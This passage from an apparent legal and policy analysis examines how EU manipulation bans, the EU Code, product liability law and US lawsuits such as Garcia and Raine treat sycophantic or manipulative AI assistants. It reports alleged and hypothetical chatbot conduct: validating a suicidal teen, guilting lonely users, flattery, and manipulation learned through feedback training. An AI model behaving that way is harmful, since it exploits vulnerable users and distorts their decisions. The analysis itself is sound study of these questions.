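The first ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make a decision they otherwise would not have made. It must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The second ban covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires material distortion of behaviour and actual or likely significant harm.

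Neither ban requires the company to have intended the harm, since each covers a system with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on these bans extend this to systems that learn manipulative techniques by themselves, for instance because training on human feedback can reward them. Williams and colleagues produced such a system when they trained a model on simulated users' approval. According to the Act's preamble, however, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, do not in themselves count as harmful manipulation, and a company could argue that a warm tone is one of these.

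Applied to five hypothetical cases, the wording gives roughly these results:

| Case | Code: harmful manipulation | Article 5: manipulative techniques | Article 5: exploiting vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers are too blunt for a user's taste | No | No | No |
| General fitness advice is dangerous for a user with an ulcer | No | No | No, because the assistant overlooked the illness |
| Habitual praise encourages a user in a manic episode to spend their savings | Unlikely | Arguable | Arguable, if the illness counts as a disability |
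| A companion app makes lonely users feel guilty when they try to leave, and some come to serious harm | Possible, if it targets many people | Likely | Unclear whether loneliness qualifies |
| An assistant tailors political messages to millions of users' fears | Yes | Likely, if significant harm follows | Only for users with a listed vulnerability |

The advice in the fitness case, a kind that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found in real conversations, could injure someone. It still falls outside all three definitions, because they cover influence that distorts people's choices and this user only received bad advice. Rules against manipulation therefore don't cover a mismatch that is unsafe but not manipulative.

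### Two lawsuits

American courts have approached the subject from the other end, starting with a death and asking whether the product was to blame.

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. Her son Sewell Setzer III had died by suicide at 14 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. She alleged that the company had designed the chatbots to seem human and keep children engaged, without adequate protection for minors.

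In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to proceed. At that stage, a court assumes that the plaintiff's account is true and asks whether the law would then offer a remedy, so Conway made no finding about what caused Sewell's death. She accepted that the app was a product under product liability law for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The alleged defects included a failure to confirm users' ages and the lack of a way to exclude indecent content. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbots' output was constitutionally protected speech.

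The court made a preliminary ruling that a chatbot app can be a product. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so there was no verdict on whether this app was defective.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025, after their son Adam died by suicide at 16. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that GPT-4o's memory, humanlike manner and constant validation made Adam dependent on it, and that the model helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged hundreds of his messages but the company did not intervene. In a general statement about ChatGPT at the time, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, but it made no admission about Adam's case.

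OpenAI denied liability in November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that his suicidal thoughts began long before he used it, and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around its protections. At that point, both sides' claims were unproven, and no court had decided whether ChatGPT was defective or had caused the death.

If the Raines' account is right, the assistant failed by matching its user's preferences too closely, giving a boy in distress the agreement he was looking for.

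### What makes a design defective

A product has a manufacturing defect when one item comes out wrong, such as a bottle with a crack in it. It has a design defect when every item is made as planned but the plan itself is unsafe. An unsafe default in an AI assistant is a design defect, because everyone gets the behaviour the developer released.

California has used two tests for design defects since a 1978 ruling by its Supreme Court. Under the first, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the second, it is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. To weigh these, courts consider how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what that design would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had for consumers.

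The expectations test is hard to apply to assistants because people are still forming their expectations of them. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described a flattering assistant as objective, so they evidently expected more impartiality than they got. But a jury might decide that everyone knows chatbots are agreeable.

The second test resembles the earlier calculation with three users, in which a blunter default protected one user but annoyed the other two. A court would also ask whether a different default could have prevented a foreseeable harm without unacceptable drawbacks, though it would give the injury much more weight than the annoyance.

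Real alternative designs are harder to compare. An assistant that ended every conversation mentioning suicide would stop some dangerous exchanges but also cut off people looking for support. A plaintiff therefore has to show that the alternative design would have been safer for someone in their position without making the product much worse for others.

The law can call the same feature both a product fault and a safety fault. Dim headlights may disappoint a driver who likes bright ones, and they may also cause a crash. Product liability compensates injuries, so only the risk of a crash makes the headlights defective under it. Someone who merely finds an assistant curt or sycophantic can cancel their subscription or perhaps complain that the company broke its contract.

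Civil plaintiffs must also prove causation, which is hard because a court, like the researchers who study chat logs, cannot observe what would have happened without the chatbot. But a plaintiff generally has to show only that the defect more likely than not contributed substantially to the harm. A jury could therefore find a company liable on evidence that would not satisfy a researcher, and the verdict would be a poor guide to how common the harm is.

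The ruling in *Garcia* also leaves open how to classify flattery. A general tendency to agree with users falls somewhere between a missing age check, which is plainly part of an app's design, and a particular opinion, which is plainly an idea. It looks like design because the developer's training produces it, but it reaches the user only as words.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product and medically recognised psychological harm as damage.

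### What each label triggers

The same behaviour leads to very different obligations depending on who classifies it and how.

| Label | What follows | When |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked danger in a company's framework | Tests and, above a threshold, safeguards that can delay a launch | Before release |
| Systemic risk under the EU Code | Assessment, safeguards, and a decision on whether the risk is acceptable | Before release and throughout the model's life |
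| Banned practice under Article 5 | Withdrawal, and a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Once a regulator acts |
| Defective design | Damages, and possibly a court order to change the product | After an injury |
| Breach of behaviour rules such as the Model Spec | Retraining or a changed system prompt | When the company chooses |
| Poor product quality | A new setting, a reply from customer support, or nothing | When the company chooses |

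Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares companies' policies with the Code, summarises the strongest European duty: signatories must base their decisions to develop, release or use a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable. The institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) adds that they must keep suitable safeguards in place throughout the model's lifecycle. But OpenAI has not yet said what level of manipulation would be unacceptable, so outsiders cannot tell what result would stop a launch.

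Reporting duties depend more on the outcome than on the label. Under the Code, a company that learns its model may have contributed to a death has 10 days to send the authorities a first report, or 15 days for serious harm to health, including mental health. A fault that no framework lists could still become reportable once it has caused such harm. California's frontier AI law sets a much higher bar because it concerns catastrophic risks, for which OpenAI's governance framework gives the example of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. Many suicides, each following a separate conversation, would not obviously count as a single incident.

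Mild harm spread over millions of people triggers almost none of this. If an assistant made each user slightly worse at judging their own quarrels, nobody would have an injury worth suing over, there would be no incident to report, and Article 5 would apply only if the assistant significantly harmed someone. The Code could apply if the total effect on society were large enough, but a company would first have to measure that effect, and none of the frameworks sets a threshold for it. Users would then depend mostly on voluntary measures, such as OpenAI's commitment that concerns about personality can block a launch. OpenAI can interpret or withdraw that commitment by itself.
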